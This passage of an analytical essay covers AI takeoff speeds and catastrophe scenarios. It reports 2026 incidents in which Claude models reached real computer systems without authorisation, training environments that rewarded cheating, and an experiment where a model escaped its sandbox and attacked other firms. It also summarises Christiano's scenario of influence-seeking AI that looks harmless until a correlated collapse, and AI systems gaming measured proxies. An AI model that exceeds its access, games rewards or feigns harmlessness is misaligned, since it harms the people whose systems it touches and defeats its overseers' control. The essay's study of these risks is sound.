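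Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training were running again, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review.

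Anthropic had also acted on earlier signs of trouble. In February it discarded three days of training after a model started writing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist. By spring, its staff were making training environments faster than its systems could check them, and some of these environments rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even so, reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

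Anthropic tested the effect of this work by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while the models Anthropic sells did nothing as bad. The experiment supports the company's view that its repairs prevented worse incidents, though it can't show how many.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. A blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. It also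 notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, though it was holding back general release of some others until it had better safeguards against misuse.

### How good were the responses?

The companies stopped valuable work within days of learning about a problem, even though they were in a race. In a hard takeoff, the 11 days OpenAI spent on repairs might be most of the time anyone had. This is evidence that slower change is safer, and it is better than any argument from principle.

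But the time they gained was short. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if the company stopped all its research for six weeks of the year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92. The actual delay covers only the initial training of one model, so it slows progress even less.

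These warnings were also unusually hard to ignore, because Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it and OpenAI could find the attackers in its own records. A gradual loss of human skill is easier to ignore, because nobody outside a plant has a reason to complain when the last operator who can run a column by hand retires.

Stopping was also fairly easy because the public didn't depend on the unreleased models, so OpenAI could switch them off for 11 days without interrupting essential services such as water. If an AI system were scheduling a country's power stations, its owner might respond to an equally serious warning by leaving it on and hoping to repair it while it ran.

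Writers also disagree about who should decide when to stop. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei (2026) himself proposes a law with mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

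### Measures that stop working

Warnings help only if people can still measure what is going wrong. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how a society could gradually lose that ability. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter or reducing the number of reported crimes. It is less useful for achieving what people really want, such as a well-informed voter or less crime, because nobody can measure those after each attempt.

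Suppose a city rewards an AI system for reducing complaints about crime. At first the system sends patrols where burglaries are common, and both crime and complaints fall. Once the easy improvements run out, it may find that making complaints harder to file reduces them more than catching burglars does. The city notices and starts to measure crime with a survey, so the system learns to influence the survey. Each correction works for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people need AI to design the corrections too, and they judge those corrections by another measure.

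Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, so sensible observers could disagree about whether the changes were bad. More time wouldn't necessarily help, because the figures people would rely on for warning would keep improving.

### Many failures at once

The same essay describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. While people can still replace them, these systems gain the most by being useful and appearing harmless. Once society reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together, the systems could gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate.

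A country can recover from the failure of almost any one service because the others still work. If the power fails, trucks bring fuel for hospital generators. If the fuel company's computers fail, its staff can take orders by telephone. But if power, fuel, telephones and payments all fail on the same day, each repair crew needs something that another crew hasn't restored yet. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is already under strain.

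A country could pass this point without any influence-seeking AI, since a bad update to a widely shared model could cause the same breakdown. A country is further from this point if it has kept crews who can run its systems by hand. Those crews protect against accidents and also remove much of a hostile system's reason to wait for one. Christiano warns that a large effort to reduce dependence on machines might be very expensive.

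He also thinks that if people quickly correct every small failure, they may never have a medium-sized one that persuades them to spend a lot of money on the larger danger. The companies' repairs in 2026 were clearly worth making, but they could have this effect if the next few years are quiet.

Christiano wrote that fast progress makes both problems worse, but that he would worry about them even if society had several years.

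### Accumulating and decisive catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose account Jedlička criticised, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to disaster. In a decisive catastrophe, an AI system takes over in one overwhelming event, as in *AI 2027*. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society over years until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

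For example, AI-generated fraud might make people distrust official messages while cyberattacks use up the repair budgets of water companies. If a severe storm damaged the treatment plants a few years later, the companies would have no money for spare pumps, and many residents would think the order to boil their water was a hoax. An investigator would find that the storm caused the disaster, even though the same storm ten years earlier would have caused only about a week of disruption.

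Precautions against one route may do little against the other. Guarding the three or four most advanced laboratories could prevent a decisive takeover but wouldn't provide a water company with spare pumps. The accumulative hypothesis is harder to test, however, because damage accumulates only when it arrives faster than people repair it, and that has to be measured separately for each industry. Damage had evidently not accumulated enough to stop the American water companies that kept running by hand in July 2026.

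### How a small lead can become decisive

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a soft takeoff, which is supposed to keep power spread among many firms and countries, might still give one group a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let that group dominate the world.

The gap in capability between two companies' AI systems can widen without either company making a sudden leap. Suppose one company follows the same path as another, six months behind. If their AI systems become twice as capable every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

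Kokotajlo drew on military history, in which armies with much newer technology have often won easily. A 20-year lead would take 20 years to build at the ordinary pace, but less than three months if technology advanced 100 times as fast. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo gave more weight to secrecy, because a leader that stops publishing can still use everything its rivals publish.

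Kokotajlo's argument is sound where ideas are concerned, but an army also needs factories, which take longer to build than software. Rivals can also steal secrets or hire away staff. A great technological lead hasn't always been decisive. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. The argument becomes much stronger if AI can also speed up factory construction.

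### A soft start and a hard finish

A soft takeoff could also turn hard. With a returns parameter *r* slightly above 1, for example, progress would look steady for years before accelerating sharply. People might then face the dangers of a hard takeoff without the working understanding that would have helped them if the hard takeoff had come early.

If a government shut down every large AI data centre today, most homes would still have electricity, but they might lose it if the shutdown came after twenty years of handing work over to AI. In that case, officials with only weeks to decide would have to either leave an uncontrollable AI running or cause a power cut that they couldn't end.

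So far, AI research seems to be changing faster than infrastructure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, while AI still controls very little of the power and water supply. If a hard takeoff came in the next year or two, most operators would therefore still be at work. The worst combination, a hard takeoff after the operators have left, becomes possible only if progress stays gradual long enough for them to leave.

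One precaution is to slow the feedback loop. Anthropic said in November that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If each generation of models takes six months to develop, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time. If AI reduced development to two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. However fast development became, a company that waited 14 days could build at most 26 generations a year, or four to six if it waited 60 to 90 days.

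The limit would thus be a small burden now and matter most in a runaway, but only if companies obeyed it. Work on safety and security is exempt, and *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. A single generation could also bring a very large improvement. Governments could enforce the limit more easily if they knew how much of AI development was already automated. Zvi notes that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, wants companies to report this.

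### What researchers expected

Researchers disagreed about these scenarios well before the recent acceleration. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included takeover by a single superintelligence, the two described in Christiano's essay, war, and deliberate misuse.

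No scenario clearly stood out, and most respondents were very unsure of their estimates. The survey is mainly of historical interest, since the respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. It also can't show whether a slow takeoff is safer, because its questions covered how a catastrophe would happen, not how likely one was at each speed.

A larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), came closer to that question. Its 2,778 respondents, who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. For each of six scenarios, more than half thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. Two of these scenarios, authoritarian control and growing inequality, could develop slowly. The respondents answered in 2023, so their views may have changed a lot since.

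### Dependence that people can still undo

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way to regain it. By this definition, people can hand over work to AI and depend on it without being permanently disempowered, as long as they can still change the arrangement or replace the system.

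Suppose an AI system runs a town's waterworks and the last operator has retired. If a neighbouring town can lend a crew, people can take the work back in a day. If the country has no crews left but the pumps still have manual controls, engineers might need several years to train new crews. That dependence would be serious and expensive, but reversible. The loss of skills would become permanent if the AI system, or the people who controlled it, could prevent the training, or if a failure killed so many people that the survivors couldn't rebuild.

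Losing a skill is rarely permanent by itself. American engineers learned to make Fogbank again, and the Navy went back to teaching navigation by the stars. In both cases, though, the existing systems kept working while people relearned, and nobody tried to stop them. During a soft takeoff, people could probably still reverse most of their dependence on AI for many years, whereas a hostile superintelligence could immediately end their chance to recover.

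Dependence on AI can also become irreversible in practice, even if a country could still end it in principle. If a country could run its power grid without AI after a week's preparation, its government could credibly threaten to switch the AI off. If preparation would take ten years, the government would have to start long before it had proof of danger, and keep paying for human crews that most voters thought they would never need.
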